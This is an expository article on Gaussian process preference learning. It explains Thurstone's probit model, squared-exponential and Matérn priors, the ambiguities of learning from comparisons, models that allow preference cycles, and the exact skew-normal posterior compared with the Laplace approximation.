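# Gaussian process preference learning and the Laplace approximation of the reward posterior

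## Learning a reward from comparisons

Gaussian process preference learning is a statistical method for estimating how much a person values each of many items, using only judgements of the form "this one is better than that one". The items might be paintings, robot movements or answers from a language model. The method assumes that the judgements depend on an unobserved function f, which gives each item a real-valued score. This function is called the *latent reward*, or utility in economics. A *comparison* is one observed judgement that item a is better than item b. The method uses a list of comparisons to estimate f and to measure the uncertainty of that estimate, including for items that nobody has compared.

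Engineers learn a reward function mainly to optimise it. A planner can search for the robot movement with the highest estimated reward, and developers train language models to produce answers that score highly under a learned reward function.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

People use rating scales differently, which is a problem with the simpler approach of asking them for scores directly. If one rater's 3 is another rater's 4, an average of ratings mixes differences between items with differences between raters. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from scores (0.697), on a measure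 that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The experts made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), which could by itself make the rankings from comparisons steadier, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, got a similar result in a much smaller study of how well captions fit images. Their eight raters worked faster when comparing than when scoring. Two raters gave the same answer on 95% of the pairs on average, while the correlation between two raters' 1–5 scores averaged only 0.65. This gap probably overstates the advantage of comparisons, because the two figures measure different things and most of the pairs were easy, with the two items about two points or more apart on the five-point scale.

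Robot designers can also have someone demonstrate the task. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives reasons to distrust demonstrations as a guide to what people want. Robot arms with many joints are hard to steer by hand, and there is evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

Each comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information. Comparisons also leave the absolute level of the rewards undetermined, because adding the same constant to every item's reward changes no comparison. They can show that one painting is better than another, but not that either is good. Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem when they converted their comparisons into scores with two standard ranking methods. The two sets of scores differed by 0.157 points on average when a few agreed ratings anchored the scale,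 and by 0.282 points without those ratings.

The assumption that a single f exists can also fail. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) builds on a theorem from economics that ties the existence of a utility function to consistent preferences. Someone who steadily prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no latent reward. A noise term can account for occasional slips but not for a stable cycle. The tutorial covers separate models for people whose choices come from several conflicting utilities.

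### Items as points in a feature space

Learning a separate number for each item would require comparisons involving every item. Researchers describe each item by a list of numbers, called its features, so that information about one item carries over to others. These features make each item a point in a feature space. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses robot trajectories, which are whole sequences of movements from a starting position. In its driving simulation, the features are the car's speed, its heading angle, the distance to the other car and the distance to the nearest lane centre. Bıyık's later experiments with a walking exoskeleton used four gait parameters, including step length and step duration.

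For text and images, the features usually come from a neural network. Minni and colleagues passed each image and its caption through a pretrained network and joined the two vectors into one point. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), the items are language models, and f is how much one user likes each one.

The choice of features matters because two items with identical features get the same reward, even if people prefer one to the other. Bıyık and colleagues concede that someone still has to design the features, because the raw trajectory usually has too many dimensions to use directly.

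### From noisy perception to a probability

Gaussian distributions describe both the noise in people's judgements and the uncertainty about the reward. A Gaussian, or normal, distribution is a bell curve determined by its mean, which is its centre, and its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and about 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean. Each pair of quantities also has a covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means. A positive covariance means that when one quantity is above its mean, the other tends to be too. Quantities are *jointly Gaussian* when every weighted sum of them is Gaussian, and their means, variances and covariances then fully determine their joint distribution.

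The model of noisy judgement comes from psychology. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples several times does not always choose the same one. Thurstone supposed that the perceived excellence of each sample varies from one comparison to the next, following a Gaussian distribution, and that the person picks whichever sample seems better at that moment.

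In present-day notation, the person perceives f(a) + δa for item a and f(b) + δb for item b. The two noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The person chooses a when f(a) + δa is larger than f(b) + δb, which is the same as δb − δa being smaller than f(a) − f(b). Variances of independent quantities add, so δb − δa is Gaussian with variance 2σ² and standard deviation s = √2·σ. This s is the *comparison noise*. It follows that

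P(a beats b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b))/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. This rule is the *probit likelihood*. Thurstone's simplest case contains the same √2, printed as 1.4142.

Suppose σ is 0.5, so s is about 0.71, and the true rewards are f(a) = 1.0 and f(b) = 0.4. The difference of 0.6 is about 0.85 times s, and Φ(0.85) is about 0.80, so the person picks the better item, a, about 80% of the time. With equal rewards, the person picks each item half the time, and with a difference of 1.5, the person picks the better item about 98% of the time.

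The formula uses the same σ for every item, but the noise can differ between items. Thurstone's companion paper of the same year, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example in which specimen B lies one of A's standard deviations above A and has 1.5 times as much noise. B then wins 71% of the comparisons, compared with 76% if the noise were equal. Most reward models for language models make a similar simplification with a slightly different noise distribution, which replaces Φ with a logistic curve and gives the Bradley–Terry model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses Thurstone's Gaussian version and lets the noise vary.

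### Bayes' rule and the Gaussian process

The probit likelihood runs from rewards to judgements. Inference has to run the other way, and Bayes' rule makes this possible:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood.

The prior is the distribution over possible rewards before any comparison. The likelihood is the probability of the observed comparisons under each possible reward. The posterior is their product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

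Suppose there are only two possibilities, equally plausible at the start. Either a is better than b by 0.6, or b is better than a by 0.6. With the noise of the earlier example, a wins a comparison with probability 0.80 under the first possibility and 0.20 under the second. After a wins once, the probability of the first possibility is 0.80. After a second win, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, and a loss in the third comparison brings it back to 0.80.

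A real reward is a function over the whole feature space, so the prior has to be a distribution over functions. A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a distribution over functions under which the rewards of any finite set of items are jointly Gaussian. It is defined by the mean reward of every item, usually zero, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the rewards of any two items. The usual kernels make this covariance high for items with similar features.

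For example, a robot might hand someone a cup at 0.2 (A), 0.3 (B) or 0.9 (C) metres per second. Before any comparison, the reward for each speed has mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.92 between A and B, 0.06 between B and C, and 0.02 between A and C. This prior is a distribution over smooth curves that plot reward against speed. On nearly every curve the rewards at A and B are close together. Across the curves, the reward at C is almost unrelated to either.

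The variance of the difference between two rewards is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. This is 0.16 for A and B (a standard deviation of 0.4) and 1.96 for A and C (a standard deviation of 1.4). If A's reward were known to be exactly 1, the expected reward of B would rise to 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The expected reward of C would rise only to 0.02, and its standard deviation would stay close to 1.

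This sharing of information is the main thing a GP adds to Thurstone's model. Thurstone needed enough judgements on each pair to estimate a proportion, and he got scale values only for the specimens in the experiment. With a GP, even one judgement on a pair is useful, and most pairs need no judgements at all.

In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) combine a GP prior on the latent reward with a probit likelihood for the comparisons. Many earlier methods treated every compared pair as a separate training case, so the size of the problem grew with the number of pairs. In Chu and Ghahramani's formulation, it grows with the number of distinct items, though computing time grows with the cube of that number. *LILO* (2025) describes their model as a standard one for pairwise preference data.

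Robotics researchers adopted GP preference learning later. Most of the earlier work on choosing questions for robot reward learning assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-designed features. Such a reward rises or falls steadily along each feature, so it cannot be highest at a moderate speed. Bıyık and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a GP and tested the new model on a robot that learned golf shots from people's comparisons. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) uses the same kind of model to tune controllers.

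### One reward or a distribution over rewards

Much reward learning produces only a single reward function, the one that best fits the comparisons. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the usual training of reward models for language models yields only such a point estimate. With few data and no prior, the best fit can be absurd. If A wins its only comparison with B, a larger gap between their rewards always makes that outcome more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

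A prior solves this problem, but a single reward function doesn't show how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose that a person has compared only A with B, the two slow handovers. The best estimate of C's reward is then close to 0, as it would be for an item that had been through many comparisons and turned out middling. The posterior distinguishes the two cases because its standard deviation is almost 1 at C and much smaller at the well-tested item.

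The spread of the posterior can help in choosing what to ask. Each answer carries at most one bit and people have limited patience, so it makes sense to ask questions whose answers are in doubt. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* adds an uncertainty estimate to an already trained reward model and uses it to select the pairs to show people. The spread also matters when a system acts on the reward, because a high estimate with a wide spread may be wrong. The reward models in *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore give an upper and a lower bound on the reward along with the estimate. Both uses require the spread to be about right, which is not guaranteed even when the posterior's peak is in the right place.

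### Why the posterior is not Gaussian

If people reported scores with Gaussian noise, the posterior would be easy to compute. A Gaussian density is the exponential of a quadratic function, so multiplying the Gaussian prior by the likelihood adds their quadratics. The posterior is then also Gaussian, and its mean and covariance follow from linear algebra.

A comparison contributes the factor Φ((f(a) − f(b))/s) instead. As the difference f(a) − f(b) grows, this factor climbs from 0 towards 1 and then levels off. It has no peak, and its logarithm is not quadratic. Write **f** for the list of rewards of all compared items and K for the matrix of prior covariances between them. After m comparisons, in which item aₖ beat item bₖ, the posterior is

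p(**f** | comparisons) ∝ exp(−½ **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**) × Φ((f(a₁) − f(b₁))/s) × … × Φ((f(aₘ) − f(bₘ))/s).

The first factor is the Gaussian prior, but the product is not Gaussian, even when the kernel and s are known exactly, and the integral needed to rescale it generally has no simple formula. Chu and Ghahramani therefore replace the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its highest point. This is called the Laplace approximation, and recent work such as *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses it.

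## What a squared-exponential prior assumes about a reward

The prior enters the posterior through the matrix K, which a kernel fills with covariances. The usual choice is the *squared-exponential kernel*,

k(a, b) = v·exp(−r²/2ℓ²),

where r is the distance between items a and b in feature space. The variance v determines how far rewards typically lie from their prior mean of zero. The *length scale* ℓ determines how fast the covariance falls with distance. The covariances in the handover example came from this kernel, with v = 1 and ℓ = 0.25 metres per second.

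We can picture ℓ by how often a random function from this prior crosses zero. Along a single feature, the function crosses zero going upward once every 2πℓ on average (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*). For the handover speeds, that is once every 1.6 metres per second, so a typical reward curve crosses zero about once, up or down, between 0 and 1 metre per second.

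Papers write the same kernel with different parameters. Chu and Ghahramani use exp(−κr²/2), so their κ equals 1/ℓ² and their v is 1. Bıyık and colleagues start from exp(−θr²), so θ equals 1/(2ℓ²). A large κ or θ therefore means a short length scale. For example, a length scale of 0.25 corresponds to κ = 16 and θ = 8.

A single ℓ makes sense only if all features share a scale. Speed in metres per second and height in metres do not, so Chu and Ghahramani also allow one κ, and therefore one length scale, per feature:

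k(a, b) = v·exp(−½ Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²).

Suppose two handovers differ by 0.1 metres per second in speed and 0.2 metres in height. With a length scale of 1 metre for height, the covariance between their rewards is 0.90. With a length scale of 0.1 metres, it is 0.12. A feature with a very long length scale has almost no effect on the covariance, so this version is called *automatic relevance determination*. Users normally fit the length scales to the comparisons, and every feature adds one more to fit.

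### Reward differences under the prior

Comparisons depend only on reward differences. Under this prior, the variance of a difference is

Var(f(a) − f(b)) = v + v − 2v·exp(−r²/2ℓ²) = 2v(1 − exp(−r²/2ℓ²)).

The table gives its value for v = 1. The last column shows how often the better of two items would win a comparison, averaged over the prior, if σ = 0.5 as in the earlier example.

| Distance r/ℓ | Correlation of the two rewards | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation | Better item wins |
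|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 85% |

Under the prior, items a tenth of a length scale apart have almost equal rewards, so people are about equally likely to prefer either one. At three length scales, the variance of the difference between the two rewards is nearly 2, the value for independent rewards. Knowing what people think of one item then tells you almost nothing about what they think of the other.

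At short distances the standard deviation of the difference is close to √v·r/ℓ, so it grows in proportion to the distance. In effect the prior limits how steep the reward can be. For the handover, the slope has a standard deviation of 4 reward units per metre per second.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Since a constant added to every reward changes no comparison, comparisons can neither confirm nor correct the level that the zero-mean prior favours. (This shift ambiguity also affects the covariance of the Gaussian approximation.)

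The scale of the reward is also ambiguous, because multiplying f and the noise by the same factor never changes a win probability. Doubling the rewards and noise in the earlier example, to 2.0, 0.8 and σ = 1, leaves the better item's chance of winning at about 80%. Comparisons can therefore determine only the ratio of the noise to the spread of the rewards. *DT-PBO* (2025) derives the same result for the MAP estimate under a simpler prior. Chu and Ghahramani fix v at 1 and fit the noise, while Benavoli divides f by the noise and fits v, but both choices describe the same family of models.

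A learned reward therefore has no natural unit except the noise. A difference equal to s means the better item wins 84% of the time. If one person's rewards are more spread out than another's in these units, we can't tell from the comparisons whether that person cares more about the items or just answers more consistently.

Without noise, we can learn even less about f from comparisons. Benavoli points out that any increasing transformation of f then produces the same comparisons, so they determine only a ranking. Errors in the judgements let us estimate the size of a difference, because people make more errors when the items have similar rewards.

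Bıyık and colleagues remove the shift ambiguity by fixing the reward at zero for one arbitrary reference item o. Their kernel, written here with ℓ, is

k(a, b) = exp(−r(a, b)²/2ℓ²) − exp(−(r(a, o)² + r(b, o)²)/2ℓ²).

The anchored kernel comes from the standard rule for conditioning a Gaussian on a known value. The rule takes the covariance between two items' rewards and subtracts the product of their covariances with f(o), divided by the variance of f(o), which is 1 here. The variance at o is then zero. Bıyık and colleagues argue that this kernel loses no generality, because subtracting the constant f′(o) from any reward f′ gives a reward that is zero at o and encodes the same preferences.

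By this argument, every preference order remains possible, but the probabilities change. Subtracting f′(o) from each random function would leave all differences unchanged, but conditioning keeps only the functions that already pass through zero at o, which shrinks some differences. With the anchor at the slowest handover, A, the prior variance of the difference between A and the fast handover C falls from 1.96 to 1.00. The effect disappears when both items in a pair are far from the anchor.

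### A reward with a cliff

A prior that limits steepness suits a reward that changes gradually. Where the true reward jumps, as at a safety boundary, predictions can be badly wrong. These errors come from the prior, so replacing the Laplace approximation with a more accurate method, or even with the exact posterior, doesn't remove them.

Suppose the cup spills at any speed above 0.6 metres per second, so the true reward is 1 below that speed and −1 above it. Suppose also that someone reports the exact rewards at 0.5 and 0.7, which makes the posterior exactly Gaussian, with no need for the Laplace approximation. At 0.61, the posterior mean is −0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the true reward of −1 is eight standard deviations below the mean. A planner that relied on this estimate would assign a mediocre reward, with little uncertainty, to a speed that spills the cup.

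The estimated reward is also wrong on the safe side, where it climbs to 1.68 at about 0.34 metres per second although the true reward is still 1. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, calls such ripples "ringing". He adds that when the user fits ℓ to the data, the length scale may instead become extremely short, and the posterior mean then drops to zero almost everywhere.

The Matérn kernels are a rougher alternative. They have a smoothness parameter ν, and for ν = 3/2 the formula is

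k(a, b) = v(1 + √3·r/ℓ)·exp(−√3·r/ℓ).

Random functions from a Matérn prior with ν = 3/2 have one derivative, and with ν = 5/2 they have two. The squared-exponential kernel is the limit as ν grows, and its functions have derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams consider 3/2 and 5/2 the most interesting values for machine learning. At ν = 1/2 the functions are very rough, and at 7/2 or above the kernel is hard to distinguish from the squared exponential using a finite set of noisy data.

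With a Matérn prior (ν = 3/2) and the same two reports, the estimate still misses the cliff. At 0.61 it is −0.12, almost as wrong as before. But the error bars are much less misleading, because the standard deviation is now 0.32, which puts the true reward 2.8 standard deviations away instead of eight. The ripple on the safe side peaks at 1.17.

If the designer knows where the boundary is, they can add a feature that marks which side an item is on, so that the model treats items on opposite sides as distant. *DT-PBO* handles unknown boundaries with a decision tree, which splits the feature space into regions and gives each region a single reward. This means it can't distinguish between items in the same region. On eight benchmark functions, it found good items about as efficiently as GP methods, and it did particularly well on rugged functions. It also uses the Laplace approximation, so its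 advantage on rugged functions comes from the different model of the reward.

### Regions without data

Chu and Ghahramani's estimate for a new item is a weighted sum of its covariances with the compared items. These covariances approach zero when the new item is far from all the compared items, so the estimate returns to the prior mean of zero and its variance returns to v. Duvenaud's rule of thumb is that extrapolation is useful only within about one length scale of the data.

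Far from the compared items, the estimated reward returns to the prior mean of zero. Zero is a middling score, because items that mostly lose tend to have negative estimates. A robot might learn from comparisons that 0.9 metres per second is too fast and still rank an untested 3 metres per second above it, because the kernel does not continue the downward trend. Only the wide posterior at 3 metres per second would show that the estimate there is uncertain.

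With enough data, even this warning can fail. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, prove that the squared-exponential prior can produce a tiny variance far from any observation. For one feature on an interval of width w, and v = 1, they show that after n exact observations of f the variance everywhere on the interval is at most

2(√2·w/ℓ)²ⁿ/n!.

The bound holds wherever the observations lie. If the interval is two length scales wide, 25 observations clustered at one end reduce the variance at the other end to below 0.005. This happens because the functions are extremely smooth. Each is *analytic*, meaning that its values on any small interval determine it everywhere.

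Karvonen and Oates show that the variance also tends to zero when the observations are noisy, though they give no rate. Their theorems cover reported values of f, and a comparison carries much less information, so a few dozen comparisons should not bring the variance close to zero, but the risk grows with the dataset. Refitting ℓ doesn't solve the problem, because a shorter length scale slows the fall in variance both near the data and far from it.

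Under a Matérn prior, the variance at an item can approach zero only if observations come arbitrarily close to it. Karvonen and Oates therefore recommend ν = 3/2 or 5/2 as the default when the user has no real prior information. Their other reason is that, with the squared-exponential kernel and ℓ = 2, eight equally spaced points on an interval of length 1 make K so nearly singular that ordinary computer arithmetic cannot invert it reliably. Programmers usually stabilise the computation by adding a small constant, which Chu and Ghahramani call a "jitter" term, to the diagonal of K. This slightly changes the model.

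### Many features

Distances between items grow with the number of features. If two items differ by half a length scale on every feature, the correlation between their rewards is 0.78 with two features, 0.61 with four and 0.01 with 36. With 36 features, comparisons involving one item provide almost no information about the other, and the method loses its main advantage over Thurstone's separate scale values. Increasing ℓ restores the correlation, but the prior then implies that no single feature matters much.

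Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features, for computational reasons. Duvenaud describes two kernels for larger numbers. One adds a separate kernel for each feature, so the reward is a sum of one-feature curves. It needs far less data, but it cannot represent a reward under which a fast handover is fine only when the cup is empty. The other first projects the features onto a few combinations of them. Duvenaud also notes that a fitted length scale that keeps shrinking as data arrive is a warning sign of a badly chosen kernel. This is useful because nobody can inspect a function of many features by eye.

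### Preferences that run in a circle

All the priors so far, smooth or rough, assume that a latent reward exists. If it does, the differences f(A) − f(B), f(B) − f(C) and f(C) − f(A) add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Benavoli shows that the GP prior therefore gives preference cycles zero probability.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90 of 100 comparisons. Every item has 100 wins and 100 losses, so the MAP estimate gives all three the same reward. The model predicts 50% for each pair, although one item in each pair wins 90% of the time. More comparisons with the same pattern only narrow the posterior around equal rewards.

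Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, drop the latent reward. They put a GP directly on a function g(a, b), the strength of the preference for a over b, and require only that g(b, a) = −g(a, b). When g is a difference of rewards, its covariance between two pairs is

k(a, c) + k(b, d) − k(a, d) − k(b, c).

Chau and colleagues replace this with

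k(a, c)·k(b, d) − k(a, d)·k(b, c),

a kernel from earlier work on intransitive relations. They prove that, with a suitable base kernel such as the squared exponential, it can approximate essentially any continuous g that meets the requirement. For three items far apart, the three preferences are almost independent under this prior, and a cycle has a probability of about one in four.

In their simulations, 30 items belonged to hidden groups, and the criterion for comparing two items depended on their groups. As the number of groups rose from one to five, the standard GP's accuracy fell considerably, while the new model's stayed fairly stable. With only one group, the items had a true ranking, and the standard GP did better than the new model when comparisons were scarce.

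Chau and colleagues also tested four real datasets. The table shows the share of held-out outcomes that each model predicted correctly.

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Standard GP | GP allowing cycles | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 35 | 104 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Flat lizard contests | 77 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| American football | 32 | 213 per season | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
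| Citations between papers | 1,025 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Both GP models used a squared-exponential base kernel and the Laplace approximation, so the gap between them most likely comes from their priors. Chau and colleagues take it as evidence that real preferences are often inconsistent with any ranking. The logistic regression results in the last column weaken that conclusion. They trained this model on each pair in both orders, which turns it into a difference of two linear rewards. Like the standard GP, it therefore cannot represent a cycle, yet it scored 0.71 on the chameleons and beat both GPs on football. Some of the standard GP's poor results must have another cause, perhaps a badly fitted length scale. The four datasets also contain no human judgements of what is better.

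Reward models for language models have the same limitation. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single score per answer imposes a total order, and instead uses a model that gives each answer a vector. In the simplest version, answers are points on a circle, and each answer beats those up to half a turn behind it. Three evenly spaced answers therefore form a cycle.

Benavoli advises against dropping the latent reward by default and prefers to model the reasons for apparent inconsistency, such as noise or several conflicting utilities. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) addresses conflicting utilities. It repeats the simulation by Chau and colleagues and adds a version in which one item beats another only if it is better on every utility. Allowing cycles also creates a practical problem for optimisation, because if A beats B, B beats C and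 C beats A, none of them is the best.

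## The exact posterior and why it is skewed

The posterior is the Gaussian prior density multiplied by one probit factor per comparison and divided by a constant, Z, that makes the total probability equal to one. It belongs to a known family of distributions, although researchers long treated it as having no usable form and approximated it instead. Its shape has a simple geometric explanation.

### A soft cut for each comparison

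Suppose a person who never makes mistakes compares two items. If we plot the winner's reward on the horizontal axis and the loser's on the vertical axis, the prior is a cloud of points around the origin. The comparison rules out the points above the diagonal, where the loser has the higher reward, so Bayes' rule removes that half of the cloud and doubles the density of the other half.

With more items, each comparison removes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Because the boundaries all pass through the origin, the remaining region is a cone. Benavoli proves that the noise-free posterior is the Gaussian prior restricted to this region. If the person contradicts themselves, the region is empty and there is no posterior.

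With noise, the probit factor falls gradually from 1 to 0 across the boundary instead of dropping abruptly. It is 0.02 where the loser's reward exceeds the winner's by 2s. Every reward keeps some density, so the posterior exists even when the comparisons contradict each other.

The logarithms of Φ and of the Gaussian prior are both concave (they curve downwards everywhere). The log posterior is their sum, up to a constant, so it is also concave and the posterior has only one peak. The posterior is skewed because a win makes a large difference in the loser's favour very unlikely but leaves the prior's tail in the winner's favour almost intact.

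### The skew Gaussian process theorem

For each comparison k, in which item aₖ beat item bₖ, define the perceived difference

uₖ = f(aₖ) − f(bₖ) + εₖ,

where the noise terms εₖ are independent Gaussians with standard deviation s. The person chooses aₖ exactly when uₖ is positive. Each uₖ is a sum of Gaussian quantities, so the rewards and the perceived differences are jointly Gaussian. The posterior is therefore the distribution of **f** given that every uₖ is positive.

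Statisticians call this kind of distribution *unified skew-normal*. It is the distribution of one Gaussian vector given that every entry of a second vector, jointly Gaussian with the first, exceeds a threshold. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals* (Durante, 2018) proved that the coefficients of a probit regression have such a posterior when their prior is Gaussian. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2021) extended the result to GP preference learning, proving that the rewards of any finite set of items, including items that nobody has compared, have a unified skew-normal posterior. The posterior over the whole reward function is therefore a *skew Gaussian process*.

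The matrix D has one row per comparison, with 1 in the winner's column, −1 in the loser's column and 0 elsewhere, so D**f** lists the winner's reward minus the loser's for each comparison.

| Ingredient | Meaning here | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Prior mean of the rewards | 0 |
| Scale | Prior covariance of the rewards | K |
| Skewness matrix | Covariance between rewards and perceived differences | KDᵀ |
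| Latent covariance, Γ | Covariance of the perceived differences | DKDᵀ + s²I |
| Thresholds | Values that the perceived differences must exceed | 0 |

Here I is the identity matrix, and published versions rescale some of these entries. The location and scale keep their prior values no matter how many comparisons are added, so they are not the posterior mean and covariance. The comparisons enter through the other three ingredients, and each comparison adds a dimension to **u**.

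The prior can also be a unified skew-normal. The posterior is then unified skew-normal too, so the posterior from one batch of data can serve as the prior for the next. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) also allows numerical scores alongside comparisons, and noise that is correlated between comparisons. *Bayesian conjugacy in probit, tobit, multinomial probit and extensions* (2022) covers a wider class of regression models.

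The posterior is exact only for the assumed model. Multiplying the probit factors assumes that the noise is independent across comparisons, but a person may misjudge an item once and repeat the error in every comparison that involves it. Benavoli simulated this with 80 comparisons among 16 room temperatures. The model with independent noise fitted the errors as if they were real preferences and understated the uncertainty. Shared errors change only the noise part of Γ, from s²I to σ²DDᵀ, so the posterior is still unified skew-normal.

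### Drawing samples

The same construction gives a recipe for drawing rewards from the exact posterior:

1. Draw **u** from a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Γ, restricted to positive values in every entry.
2. Draw **r** from an ordinary Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance K − KDᵀΓ⁻¹DK.
3. Set **f** = **r** + KDᵀΓ⁻¹**u**.

Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary GP regression. If the person had reported the size of each perceived difference, the posterior would be Gaussian with mean KDᵀΓ⁻¹**u** and the covariance in step 2. Since the person reported only the signs, step 1 draws sizes that agree with them, and all of the skewness comes from this step. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the draws of **u** do not depend on the item whose reward we want, so a program can reuse them for every new item.

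Step 1 is the hard part. The obvious method is to draw from the unrestricted Gaussian and discard any draw with a negative entry. Suppose ten items are far apart in feature space, and nine noise-free comparisons rank them from best to worst. All 10! orders are equally likely before the comparisons, so this method keeps only about one draw in 3.6 million. Markov chain samplers avoid discarding so many draws.

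### Why means and probabilities remain costly

The constant Z is the probability that all m perceived differences are positive, which is an integral of a Gaussian density over m dimensions. One comparison gives Z = 1/2. For two comparisons whose perceived differences have correlation ρ,

Z = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

There is no general elementary formula from four dimensions on, so a computer has to estimate the integral numerically.

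Other summaries need more such integrals. Durante's formula for the posterior mean requires one integral in m dimensions and m integrals in m − 1 dimensions. The win probability for a new comparison is the probability of the m old outcomes together with the new one, divided by the probability of the old outcomes alone. Each new pair therefore requires its own integral in m + 1 dimensions.

Durante considers direct evaluation practical up to a few hundred observations, or more if only a few integrals are needed. An active learner needs many integrals because it scores a large number of candidate questions after every answer. Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023) judge in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* that direct evaluation can be unrealistic for active learning.

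### One comparison in closed form

A single comparison needs no numerical integration. Let d = f(winner) − f(loser), with prior variance τ². The perceived difference u = d + ε is positive half the time under the prior, so Z = 1/2 and the posterior density is

p(d | win) = 2·N(d; 0, τ²)·Φ(d/s).

Here N(d; 0, τ²) is the prior density of d. The result is the ordinary one-dimensional skew-normal distribution. Durante derives it as the simplest case of the theorem and shows that it becomes more skewed as τ/s grows.

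**Mean.** If we knew u, the expected value of d would be u·τ²/(τ² + s²). A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ² + s² has an average of √(2/π)·√(τ² + s²) over its positive half. Multiplying the two gives

E(d | win) = √(2/π)·τ²/√(τ² + s²).

**Variance.** The pairs (d, u) and (−d, −u) are equally likely under the prior, so the sign of u carries no information about d². The average of d² therefore remains τ². Subtracting the squared mean gives

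Var(d | win) = τ²(1 − (2/π)·τ²/(τ² + s²)).

**Chance that the winner is really worse.** Write d = τx and ε = sy, where x and y are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The win restricts it to a half-plane, an angle of π. The part of that half-plane with negative x is a wedge of angle arctan(s/τ), so

P(d < 0 | win) = arctan(s/τ)/π.

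**Chance that it wins again.** The perceived differences in the two comparisons share d but have separate noise, so their correlation is τ²/(τ² + s²). Dividing the two-comparison formula for Z by 1/2 gives

P(second win | first win) = 1/2 + arcsin(τ²/(τ² + s²))/π.

The table gives the values of these formulas at τ = 1. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 0 for any Gaussian.

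| | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of d | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Variance of d | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Skewness of d | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Winner really worse | 25% | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| Winner wins again | 67% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

With s = 1, the posterior is almost symmetric. At s = 0.1, it is close to the right half of a Gaussian, and its peak, where the Laplace approximation is centred, is at only 0.24. Reducing the noise another tenfold barely changes the posterior mean or variance, although the probability that the winner is actually worse keeps falling roughly in proportion to s. Even a perfectly reliable comparison removes only 2/π, or 64%, of the variance, because it shows the sign of the difference but not its size.

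The same answer can justify different conclusions, depending on the prior. In the handover example, s is 0.71, and τ is 1.4 for A and C (a slow and a fast speed) but 0.4 for A and B (both slow). If A wins a single comparison, the chance that the other speed is really better is 15% when that speed is C and 34% when it is B.

### Where the skewness shows up

The difference between two rewards is usually more skewed than either reward. Suppose both items have prior variance 1, their rewards are independent, and s = 0.1. After one comparison, the difference has a skewness of 0.98, while the winner's reward has a skewness of only 0.14. The winner's reward is half the difference plus half the sum of the two rewards. The comparison does not affect the sum, which stays Gaussian and so reduces the skewness of the winner's reward. A plot of individual rewards can therefore look nearly Gaussian even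 when the differences, on which every prediction depends, do not.

Mixed results reduce the skewness. If each of two items beats the other once, the two likelihood factors are mirror images and the posterior of the difference is symmetric again. Skewness persists most for items that always win or always lose, which probably include the best items.

Benavoli and colleagues simulated larger cases. In one, they drew 45 comparisons among 25 points on a wavy one-dimensional function and found strong skewness in the differences from the best point. Their prior variance was 50. If the noise had a standard deviation of about 1, differences between distant items were typically ten times the noise, and at that ratio even one comparison gives a skewness near 1. In another simulation, numerical scores covered one part of the range and 30 comparisons covered the rest. The posterior was symmetric where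 there were scores and very skewed where there were only comparisons.

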